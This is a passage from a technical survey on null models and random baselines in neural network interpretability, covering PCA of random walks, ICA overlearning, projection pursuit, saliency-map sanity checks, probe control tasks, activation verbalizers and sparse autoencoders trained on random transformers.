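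$$\lambda_k = \frac{1}{2\left[1-\cos(\pi k/N)\right]} \approx \frac{N^2}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

Since the sum of $1/k^2$ over all $k$ is $\pi^2/6$, component $k$ accounts for a share

$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

of the variance. The first component gets 61%, the second 15% and the first twelve together 95%, in a process with no preferred direction and possibly thousands of dimensions.

The path also looks orderly, because its position along component $k$ at step $t$ is proportional to $\cos(\pi k t/N)$. Plotting one component against another gives a Lissajous curve, the figure drawn by a point that oscillates at one frequency horizontally and another vertically. Because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, the first two components give a parabola. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these predictions closely. The result also holds for non-Gaussian steps, as long as they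 average zero, have finite variance and spread over many more dimensions than there are steps.

Parallel analysis would not detect this problem. Shuffling each column destroys the order in time, so the first component of the shuffled walk would hold well under 1% of the variance, and the original walk's 61% would look highly significant. A set of simulated random walks would be a suitable null model, for the same reason that a slow climate record should be tested against coloured noise rather than white noise.

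The practical question behind this work was how to interpret pictures of neural network training. Researchers had applied PCA to a network's weights as they changed during training and found that the first two components explained most of the variance. A random walk would give a similar result, so this finding does not by itself show that training takes place in a small subspace.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared real training with a random walk. They trained a linear model for 10,000 steps on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. They also trained ResNet-50-v2, an image-recognition network with about 25 million parameters, for 150,000 steps on the larger ImageNet collection. They recorded the parameters at every step for 1,500 steps at the beginning, middle and end of training. ResNet had too many parameters for PCA, so they first projected them onto 30,000 random dimensions.

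The variances for ResNet generally matched those of a random walk, except that the first component's variance was much larger, particularly at the end of training. The paths in the middle of training looked almost identical to those of a random walk, apart from a slight outward turn at the ends of the parabola. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein concluded that the network drifts in a consistent direction over long stretches. This is a good use of a null model, because the excess in the first component is evidence about training, while the curves and the dominance of a few components also appear in a random walk and so are not.

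The linear model, by contrast, moved in a more consistent direction than a random walk early in training. By the middle, its variances had flattened out, apart from the first, and resembled those of a random walk with a pull towards a centre. Each step of such a walk removes a fraction $\alpha$ of the distance from the centre, then adds a random part. A walk that starts at the centre behaves like one without the pull for about $1/(\alpha(2-\alpha))$ steps, or 500 steps if $\alpha$ is 0.001, and then wanders over a sphere. A short recording of it could therefore look like a random walk without the pull.

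These results are about weights, but the activations an SAE is trained on are not independent either, because tokens from one passage share a topic, a style and often the same words. Korznikov and colleagues used passages of 512 tokens, so 500 million tokens contain just under a million passages. Even if each passage counted as a single sample, noise eigenvalues would stay in a narrow range, between about 0.91 and 1.10. The problem again lies with individual latents. A latent for a particular court case might be active on 5,000 tokens that all come from 20 documents, which is far less evidence than 5,000 independent tokens would provide. Shuffling the tokens before training doesn't solve this, because they still come from the same 20 documents.

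### Selection by the objective: independent component analysis

PCA needs only variances and correlations. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses more of the data's distribution, and this gives it more ways to fit noise. It assumes that the observed signals $\mathbf{x}$ are mixtures of hidden sources $\mathbf{s}$ that are statistically independent of one another:

$$\mathbf{x} = A\mathbf{s}$$

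Both the mixing matrix $A$ and the sources are unknown. The usual example is a room with several speakers and several microphones, where each microphone records a different mixture of the voices. ICA exploits the fact that a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to a normal distribution than the variables themselves. To undo the mixing, it searches for combinations of the signals that are as far from normal as possible. One measure of this is the kurtosis, which for a signal $y$ with mean 0 and variance 1 is

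$$\text{kurt}(y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} y_t^4 - 3$$

It is about 0 for a normal distribution and positive when the signal is mostly near zero with occasional large values, as speech is.

The signal of 500 samples with the highest kurtosis is practically zero everywhere except at one point. To have variance 1, the spike at that point must be about 22.4 high, which gives the signal an excess kurtosis of about 497. A Laplace distribution has an excess kurtosis of only 3. So if ICA can construct a spike, it will select the spike over almost any real source.

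A decomposition can find components in noise when the data has about as many dimensions as samples. With 500 signals and 500 samples, finding a combination of the signals that takes chosen values means solving 500 equations with 500 unknowns. This is nearly always possible, so the result depends on the objective and hardly at all on the data.

Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja illustrate this in the standard textbook, *Independent Component Analysis* (2001), with three artificial sources of 500 samples each. They made 500 different mixtures of the three, added very little noise to each, and reduced the number of dimensions with PCA before running two ICA algorithms. With 3 dimensions, both algorithms recovered the sources. With 50, the sources were still visible but noisier. With 400, both algorithms returned spikes instead of the sources, although the data still contained them.

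The textbook then smooths the mixtures with a moving average over 10 samples and again keeps 50 dimensions. This time the algorithms return rounded bumps and none of the sources. Smoothing over 10 samples makes neighbouring values nearly equal, so 500 samples are equivalent to only about 50 independent ones, the same as the number of dimensions. The bumps are spikes widened by the correlation between samples.

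Natural recordings can produce bumps without any smoothing. *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA* (Särelä and Vigário, 2003) reported spikes when there were too few samples or a lot of noise, and bumps when the data had a $1/f$ spectrum, like the pink noise of the previous section. It showed both in artificial signals and in magnetoencephalograms, which are recordings of the brain's magnetic fields. Särelä and Vigário considered the bumps the more serious problem and argued that it has no solution within the strict ICA model. In a brain recording, a single smooth bump could easily be mistaken for a response to a stimulus.

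An SAE's objective also selects for rare, strong activity. If the encoder keeps 160 of 73,728 latents for each token, the average latent is active on about 0.2% of tokens, even if the activations are Gaussian noise. Sparse activity is therefore a result of the method's settings, not a discovery about the network. An SAE could still fail to reconstruct noise well at that setting, so sparsity combined with good reconstruction is somewhat better evidence. How much better depends on how well other dictionaries reconstruct activations at the same sparsity, including the dictionaries with random parts that Korznikov and colleagues used as baselines.

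### Projection pursuit on Gaussian noise

Projection pursuit, a related method, searches for directions along which the data look interesting, which usually means far from Gaussian. In *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, Diaconis and Freedman (1984) proved that under suitable conditions most projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian, even if the data themselves are not. A non-Gaussian projection would therefore be surprising if its direction had been chosen at random, but it is less surprising when found by a search for such directions.

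Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, worked out what such a search can find in pure Gaussian noise as the numbers of dimensions and samples both grow. The answer depends on the ratio $\gamma$ from the Marchenko–Pastur formula:

- If $\gamma$ tends to infinity, some projection of the noise approximates any distribution one cares to name.
- If $\gamma$ settles at a finite value above zero, some non-Gaussian distributions are possible but not all.
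- If $\gamma$ tends to zero, every projection is Gaussian.

Two-dimensional projections of noise can also show structure. *Kurtosis-based projection pursuit for matrix-valued data* (2021) cites a proof by Pires and Branco that when the number of dimensions is at least the number of samples minus one, any arrangement of the points can be found as a projection, up to stretching and shifting. For example, 100 points of noise in 99 dimensions can be projected so that they form a ring or a letter of the alphabet.

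For the middle case, Montanari and Zhou (2022), in *Overparametrized linear dimensionality reductions*, showed how far a projection of the noise can be from a standard normal distribution. The greatest possible Wasserstein distance, roughly how far one must move the points of one distribution to turn it into another, is $\sqrt{\gamma}$, and the first principal component reaches it. Its projection is still normal in shape, with a variance of $(1+\sqrt{\gamma})^2$, the upper end of the Marchenko–Pastur range. They also showed that when there are more samples than dimensions, no projection of the noise can collapse onto a few separate points.

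A projection can exist even if a computer can't find it. Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026), in *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*, characterised exactly which distributions a large class of algorithms, including many based on gradients, can find by projecting Gaussian noise. On their account, a projection suggests real structure when its distribution is outside this set. This comparison accounts for what the search can find in noise, but it applies only to that class of algorithms and to Gaussian noise.

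For 500 million samples in 2,304 dimensions, $\sqrt{\gamma}$ is about 0.002, so every projection of Gaussian noise would be almost perfectly normal. If the activations along a latent's direction are clearly non-Gaussian, searching Gaussian noise for an unusual direction can't explain it. But a random network that processes ordinary text probably has non-Gaussian activations too, because some words are far more common than others, so training may not be the cause.

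Bickel and colleagues also found that projections using only a few of the original variables remain Gaussian even when the dimensions far outnumber the samples. An SAE's sparsity does not give the same protection, because it limits only the number of latents active at once. The direction of each latent can still use all 2,304 dimensions.

### The best match among many random directions

Researchers often argue that a latent is meaningful by showing that its direction is close to another direction, such as one from a probe or another SAE. They usually measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In a large dictionary, some latent will match fairly well by chance, and we can estimate how well.

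Take one fixed direction and $M$ random ones in $n$ dimensions. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, show that the angles between random directions cluster tightly around 90 degrees when $n$ is large. The cosine is then close to normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance $1/n$. The chance that one random direction has a cosine above $t$ is roughly $e^{-nt^2/2}$, so the expected number above $t$ is

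$$M e^{-nt^2/2}$$

The best match should lie near the value of $t$ at which this number falls to 1, which gives

$$t \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln M}{n}}$$

For the 73,728 latents and 2,304 dimensions of the Gemma SAE, $\ln M$ is 11.2 and the best match is about 0.10, an angle of 84 degrees. This approximation is slightly high, and a more exact calculation gives 0.09. A dictionary ten times as large would raise the approximate value only to 0.11, because it depends on the logarithm of $M$.

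Finding the closest pair within the dictionary, rather than the closest match to one direction, means comparing about 2.7 billion pairs. If the directions were random, the closest pair would have a cosine of about $\sqrt{4\ln M/n}$, or 0.14, according to Cai and colleagues' result for the smallest angle. A cosine of 0.7 between two latents is therefore far higher than random directions would produce in this space.

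That conclusion depends heavily on the number of dimensions. If most of the variance in the activations lies in 100 directions, and the latents point mainly along those, then $n$ in the formula should be closer to 100 than to 2,304. At $n = 100$, the best match by chance rises from 0.10 to about 0.47. Two dictionaries fitted to the same activations will both have latents that tend to point along the directions of high variance, so some of their agreement will come from the covariance of the data. A fairer baseline would be random directions drawn with the same covariance as the activations.

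The formula also applies to correlations, with the number of examples in place of the number of dimensions. Suppose someone labels 100 sentences as polite or rude and looks for the latent whose activity correlates best with the label. If all 73,728 latents were unrelated to politeness and their activity were roughly normal, the best correlation would be about 0.47. With 10,000 sentences it would be about 0.05. These numbers are only a guide, because real latents are inactive on most sentences and overlap with one another. A direct check is to shuffle the labels repeatedly and record the best correlation across the whole dictionary after each shuffle.

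## What do saliency maps and probes report on untrained networks?

A random network has learned nothing, but its activations still preserve much of a photograph's layout and still depend on the words of a sentence, so analyzing them can produce sensible results. Researchers found this with saliency maps and probes in 2018, several years before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder on a random network. Much of the debate over what such results mean began with that work.

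### Randomising a network layer by layer

The simplest saliency map uses the gradient. If $S_c(\mathbf{x})$ is the network's score for class $c$ on image $\mathbf{x}$, the map is

$$E(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial \mathbf{x}}$$

which gives, for each pixel, how fast the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. Gradient maps look grainy, so researchers invented many variants that give cleaner pictures. Nobody knew what the correct map should be, and people often judged the variants by eye.

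Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed comparing a trained network's maps with those from the same network after randomising its weights. If a method gives the same map for both, the map cannot explain anything the network learned. In the main test, cascading randomisation, they randomised the trained weights block by block, starting at the output, until none remained. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. They also randomised one layer at a time while keeping the others, and repeated the tests on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing.

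They measured the similarity of two maps in several ways. Spearman's rank correlation compares how the maps rank the pixels, and they computed it on both the signed scores and their absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the two maps. The last measure compares the directions of the edges in each map.

| Method | How it scores a pixel | After randomising the weights |
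|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the class score | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Feature maps of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their average gradients | Map changes |
| Gradient × input | Gradient times pixel value | Signs change, outline of the object stays |
| Integrated Gradients | Pixel value times the average gradient on a path from a blank image | Signs change, outline of the object stays |
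| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero at each ReLU on the way back | Map hardly changes |
| Guided GradCAM | Product of guided backpropagation and GradCAM | Map hardly changes |

For both gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, the measures of similarity disagreed. The signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the absolute values stayed correlated, and the bird in the example photograph remained recognisable after several more steps. Both methods multiply by the input, which explains the disagreement. If 80% of an image is black, with pixel values of zero, the product there is zero whatever the gradient is. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying an image by random vectors, and its structure remained visible.

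They also showed how a random network can produce a plausible map without any such multiplication. Take a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter $w$ over a grey image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{(p,q)} a_{pq}\, w_{p-i,\,q-j}$$

where the sum runs over the nine positions $(p,q)$ in the 3 × 3 square centred on the pixel, and $a_{pq}$ is 1 if the ReLU at that position is active and 0 if not. In an even region such as a clear sky, neighbouring ReLUs are all in the same state and the gradient is constant. At an edge their states differ, so the gradient changes. The map therefore traces edges even when the filter is random. An ordinary edge detector, which involves no network, gave pictures very similar to those of guided backpropagation.

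The second test kept the same architecture and training procedure but shuffled the labels of the training images. The networks memorised the shuffled labels to more than 95% accuracy on the training set, but did no better than guessing on new images. Their gradient maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the true labels. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as important, and maps from the two methods that multiply by the input still showed its shape. Adebayo and colleagues warned that an analyst could easily mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

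### Objections to the saliency test

Some of the failures depend on how one displays the maps. Sundararajan and Taly pointed out in 2018 that Integrated Gradients passes if the comparison keeps the signs, which agrees with the signed correlations above. Unsigned heat maps still look nearly the same before and after randomization, so the warning applies to them. The type of input also matters. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found that the conclusions about images did not carry over directly to text. They also traced the similarity between maps to the multiplication by the input.

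Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of task. An MNIST image contains one digit on an empty background. A good map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and a random network that responds to any bright stroke will highlight it too. The two maps then agree because of the image, whatever the saliency method does. In causal terms, the task is a confounder, since it determines both what the trained network learned and which images the test uses. Yona and Greenfeld therefore propose averaging the difference over all the tasks $t$ from which the image could have come:

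$$\Lambda(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_t \left[E(\mathbf{x}; M_t) - E(\mathbf{x}; M')\right] \Pr(t \mid \mathbf{x})$$

Here $M_t$ is the network trained on task $t$ and $M'$ is the random network.

They then built tasks in which the correct map should differ from that of a random network. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. On an intact digit, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for this network and a random one. In another, they paired photographs of objects from two groups, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both objects for the random one. The plain gradient did equally well.

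These examples refute the strong claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. But they are only a few maps judged by eye, and they don't help someone with an ordinary ImageNet classifier, whose guided backpropagation maps barely change when its weights change. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test, done carefully, is too weak a basis for choosing between methods, because both methods pass it.

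In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) investigated why two kinds of evaluation give conflicting results for guided backpropagation. The method does badly in weight randomisation tests. But when they blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and measured how far the prediction fell, it clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. They found two reasons for the conflict.

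The first is that noise gets a good score. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of a patch in the two maps, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a constant. If a "saliency method" returned fresh random numbers each time, the covariance would be about zero and the similarity very low, so this useless method would pass with top marks. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave rather like noise, which may account for part of their good result.

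The second reason is that randomising from the top preserves much of the network's behaviour. Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of VGG-16, an image classifier, and randomised the rest. They made maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output, dividing the score among the neurons of each earlier layer. The maps still highlighted faces, hats and the outline of a fish, and still ignored grass and the surface of a lake. If the lower layers do not respond to the lake, nothing above them can depend on it, so a faithful map has to ignore the lake before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose two equally large groups of neurons feed into a random neuron, and the activations in one group are five times as large. By a theorem in the paper, if the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the weaker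 group's contribution exceeds it only about 6% of the time. In networks with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, randomising that layer may barely change the output.

Binder and colleagues seem right to conclude that the test should be used only to decide whether randomisation has any effect on a map, and never to rank the methods that pass. Their second argument explains similarity between maps only while some trained layers remain. At the last step of the cascade, no trained layers remain, and guided backpropagation's maps had still hardly changed.

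*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) introduced two variants that repair the test, and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) develops them further. Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test) reduces the effect of noise by sampling. Efficient MPRT randomises all the weights at once, so the result no longer depends on the order of the layers, and it replaces the similarity measure with a measure of how much more complex the map becomes. A method that returns noise no longer gains from doing so, since its maps are about as complex before randomisation as after. The variants give more reliable scores, but they still measure sensitivity to the weights, and a map can be sensitive to the weights and still be wrong.

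### Control tasks for probes

A probe is itself trained, so it can learn a task on its own. Early studies checked for this with random encoders, which are untrained networks that turn words into vectors. Conneau and colleagues in 2018, and Hewitt and Manning in 2019, found that probes recovered linguistic information from randomised representations with high accuracy. Zhang and Bowman reported in 2018 that the difference between trained and random representations was easier to see when the probe had few training examples. This is probably because a probe with enough examples can memorise the answer for each word, and a random encoder allows this if it gives different words different vectors.

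Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this capacity to memorise directly. They kept the trained network and replaced the labels. For part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, they drew one of the 45 tags at random for each word in the vocabulary and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. "Cat" might always be an adverb, for instance. No network could have learned these tags from language, so a probe can only succeed by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They then defined

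$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A second task was to find each word's head, the word it depends on grammatically. The control randomly assigned each vocabulary word one of three rules for its head: the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last.

They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, using about 40,000 training sentences. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

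| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Grammatical head, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Grammatical head, hidden layer of 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on parts of speech, but it learned meaningless tags almost as well as real ones. On grammatical heads, it learned the meaningless rules slightly better than the real ones. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy and nearly quadrupled selectivity. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

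Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the network. A linear probe predicted parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small lead in accuracy may only mean that individual words are easier to identify there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), by Pimentel and colleagues, agrees that probes need baselines but objects to control tasks. A control task has to treat "love" as always a noun or always a verb, while in English it can be either. The best a probe can do on such a task is memorise a list, which is a poor model of a linguistic task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), by Voita and Titov, measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who has the activations,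 including the bits needed to describe the probe. A probe that memorises a long list needs many bits even if it is accurate, so the researcher does not have to use a control task to choose the probe's size.

Large probes raise a further problem. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reads out a property by prompting the language model instead of training a separate classifier. This method scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, which uses random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. That small gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but a comparison with random models had suggested the opposite. The paper traces the conflict to the mistaken assumption that success on random tags can only come from the probe. A network that encodes each word's identity makes the tags easier to memorise, so the control score also depends on the network. If success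 came only from the probe, the probe should be able to learn the tags from any representation, including a random one.

Researchers have since adapted control tasks to test for shortcuts that a probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will work when patched (copied) into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label. A stricter one shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the stricter control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

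### Three probe experiments on 100 random networks

In three experiments, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* keeps the real labels and trains the same kind of probe on 100 random networks, whereas control tasks keep the trained network and change the labels. The p-value is essentially the share of random networks whose probes do at least as well as the trained network's, so with 100 random networks it cannot go below about 0.01. Each experiment uses ten-fold cross-validation, which tests the probe on each tenth of the data after training it on the other nine tenths.

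In the first experiment, a linear probe on each layer of BERT predicted whether a film review sentence was positive or negative from the average of its token activations, using 1,000 sentences. The probes did much better than random guessing at every layer of the trained network, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those on random networks. The later layers did show a clear upward trend relative to the random networks.

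The second experiment also uses BERT, this time to predict the part of speech of each token in 500 sentences from a standard news dataset. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, as in earlier work. The results again looked strong compared with always guessing the most common tag, but the effects were much smaller compared with the random networks, and only those in the middle layers remained significant.

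The third experiment tests a claim about world models. Gurnee and Tegmark had found that linear probes could predict the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations, which some took as evidence that the model had learned a map. The experiment probes the activations of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, averaged over the tokens of each place name. The score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe predicts. The random networks here keep Pythia's trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, and only the layers above them are random.

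The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer. Pythia's trained layers scored slightly higher than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 times the standard deviation among the random networks. So training added something, but much of the apparent map was already in the token embeddings. Perhaps names from the same region share word pieces, or tokens from the same region occur in similar texts.

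The figure of 25 means that the difference is very unlikely to be an accident of one random draw, but the difference need not be large. If the random networks' scores varied by only 0.004, a difference of 0.1 would be enough to produce that figure. Random layers also damage the information in the embeddings, so a trained layer could score higher just by leaving the embeddings unchanged. Showing that the later layers build a better map therefore also requires comparing their scores with the 0.45 available from the embeddings.

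### Beating chance but not the random network

We can work out why a random network does so well on sentiment. Suppose each word $w$ has a random vector $\mathbf{e}_w$ and we average the vectors of the $n$ words in a sentence. A linear probe with weights $\mathbf{u}$ then computes

$$\mathbf{u} \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{e}_{w_i} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{e}_{w_i}$$

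The right-hand side gives every word a fixed score and averages the scores over the sentence. BERT's vectors have 768 entries, so the probe can set the scores of up to 768 words independently, which is enough to give "wonderful" a high score and "awful" a low one. Random layers distort these vectors, but skip connections preserve much of them. For parts of speech the probe needs even less, because many words nearly always have the same tag.

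Comparing a probe with chance and comparing it with probes on random networks can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a probe on a trained network classifies the sentiment of 1,000 sentences with 74% accuracy. Guessing would give 50%, with a standard error of 1.6 points, so the probe is about 15 standard errors above chance. If probes on random networks average 72% with a standard deviation of 2 points, the trained network is only one standard deviation above them, and roughly one random network in six would do as well. The trained network's activations therefore contain information about sentiment, but there is no good evidence that training made that information easier to read.

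The probes' accuracy shows that BERT's activations carry information about sentiment, and that its early layers carry information about parts of speech. The random network's activations also carry this information, because it comes from the words. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point about its own results, and says the quantity of interest is how much the trained network adds to the random one.

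Training could have had an effect even if it added no accuracy in this test. A probe on a random network can rely on word counts, while a trained network might represent what the sentence means, but both could reach the same accuracy on sentences where word counts are enough. Sentences such as "not as bad as I had feared" would separate them better, since the answer depends on how the words combine. The upward trend in BERT's later layers also suggests that a larger sample might find a difference. None of these comparisons shows whether the network uses the information, because testing that requires changing the activations and observing the output.

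### Descriptions of activations in words

Newer tools replace the probe with a language model, called a verbalizer, that describes the activations of the model under study (the target) in words or answers questions about them. A verbalizer has far more knowledge than any probe, so the concern that the tool supplies the answer itself is stronger than it is for probes. If the target is given "Alice was born in Paris" and the verbalizer describes Alice as French, the verbalizer may have recovered the sentence from the activations and inferred her nationality itself.

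*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two such tools on an existing benchmark, which asks for facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. Patchscopes inserts an activation into the verbalizer while it processes a prompt, with no extra training. LIT first trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations. The baseline was the same language model given only the input text and the question. With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT answered 64% of the questions correctly on average, Patchscopes 38% and the baseline 64%. With Ministral 8B, the figures were 61%, 27% and 68%. High scores on this benchmark therefore do not show that a tool has extracted any information beyond the input text.

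They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from one layer's activations, to test whether the activations contain enough information to do so. They gave the imperfect reconstructions to an ordinary Llama, which did better than LIT on one of the six kinds of question, about as well on three and worse on two. Reading back the text could therefore explain most of LIT's performance, though this doesn't prove that LIT works that way.

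A harder test uses facts that the target has learned and the verbalizer has not. Li and colleagues invented people, gave them attributes such as a country and a favourite food, and fine-tuned the target on their biographies. When the attributes fitted the stereotype suggested by the name, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the attributes were shuffled among the people, its accuracy was 3%. The target had learned the shuffled facts, but the verbalizer still tended to give the stereotyped answers. When the attributes were made-up words, both tools scored zero. This result is weaker evidence, because a verbalizer may be unable to produce a word it has never seen.

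In two further experiments, the verbalizer was also taught the made-up facts. Averaged over the six attributes, LIT scored about 24% when the target had learned the facts and 27% when it had not, and Patchscopes scored about 35% and 37%, so the target's knowledge made no visible difference. However, a simple probe on the activations of the target that had learned the facts reached only about 25%, even though each attribute had at most ten possible values. Those activations may therefore have held little that any tool could read.

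Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) say in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that this problem, called text inversion, makes it hard to evaluate activation oracles, which are verbalizers trained on a broad mix of questions. They released a set of tests for evaluating them. The original *Activation Oracles* (2025) compares its oracles with language models that had no such training, which scored near chance. This comparison shows that the training works, but not whether the oracles are reading the target or the text. The paper also says the untrained models were probably mostly confused by the prompt format.

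A better control keeps the text the same and changes the target model's weights. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. A natural language autoencoder consists of one model trained to describe an activation in words and another trained to rebuild the activation from that description. The same autoencoder, without retraining, gave three different answers when applied to three fine-tuned versions of one base model processing identical text. Text inversion can't explain the differences, because the text was the same each time. This is good evidence that such tools can extract information from the activations beyond the input text, at least when fine-tuning has added one strong concept.

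An oracle's failure to name the secret word is weaker evidence. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) notes that an oracle may give the right word a fair probability, or produce a closely related word, without writing the right one. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) found that all four oracles they tested were more accurate when scoring each word on a list of candidates than when answering freely.

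Correct answers also need to be compared with a baseline, because verbalizers produce some words often regardless of the target. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) counts how often descriptions of each fine-tuned model mention the secret words of the others. Most of these false positives were rare, but with Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models that had a different secret word. Even if every description of the "book" model mentioned the word, a mention would be only 2.5 times as likely for that model as for the others.

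## Can sparse autoencoders tell a trained transformer from a random one?

The usual scores for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) often do not distinguish a trained transformer from a random one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with trained weights and on the same models with random weights, and found the latents about equally easy to describe in words. They first released the paper in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and suggested that SAEs give limited insight into what a network has learned. For the version at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, they changed the title to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* and attributed the result to the scores instead. Other tests do distinguish trained networks from random ones, mainly tests of properties that cannot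 be identified from a single word.

### Five versions of each model

The experiments used Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Heap and colleagues compared five versions of each:

| Version | Weights in the layers | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Random layers | Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Trained |
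| Random layers and embeddings | Gaussian noise, as above | Gaussian noise, as above |
| Step 0 | The model's actual starting weights, before any training | Starting weights |
| Control | Trained | A fresh Gaussian vector each time a token occurs |

Matching the mean and variance of each matrix matters because the scale of the weights affects how quickly activations grow from layer to layer. The starting weights, at step 0, aren't matched in this way. On the reconstruction measures, the two versions with matched noise were closer to the trained model than step 0 was, especially in the larger models. Someone who compared the trained model only with step 0 might therefore mistake an effect of weight scale for an effect of learning.

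Heap and colleagues used TopK SAEs with 32 active latents per token and 64 latents per activation dimension, which gives 32,768 latents for the smallest model and 262,144 for the largest. They trained each SAE on the vectors passed between layers, using 100 million tokens of web text, and then drew 100 latents at random from each. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 wrote the descriptions and took the fuzzing and detection tests. The scores are AUROCs, so guessing gives 0.5.

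### Similar scores for trained and random networks

The trained and random versions had similar auto-interpretability scores at every model size, while the control stayed near chance. The paper shows the averages only in plots, but it gives exact fuzzing scores for 16 randomly chosen latents from each version of the largest model. These scores average 0.85 for the trained model, 0.84 to 0.87 for the three random versions, and 0.49 for the control. With so few latents, the differences among the trained and random versions aren't meaningful, but the gap between them and the control is clear.

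Reconstruction told much the same story. Explained variance was broadly similar for trained and random networks and often far lower for the control. A third measure, loss recovered, asks how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

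Here $L$ is the prediction loss, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after setting the activations to zero. The SAEs on trained Pythia models scored about as well as other SAEs in the literature. But the measure is meaningless for a random network, which predicts text very badly even with its original activations, so the ratio only compares one bad loss with another. Loss recovered therefore can't be used to compare SAEs on trained and random networks, though it can be useful for comparing SAEs on a trained model.

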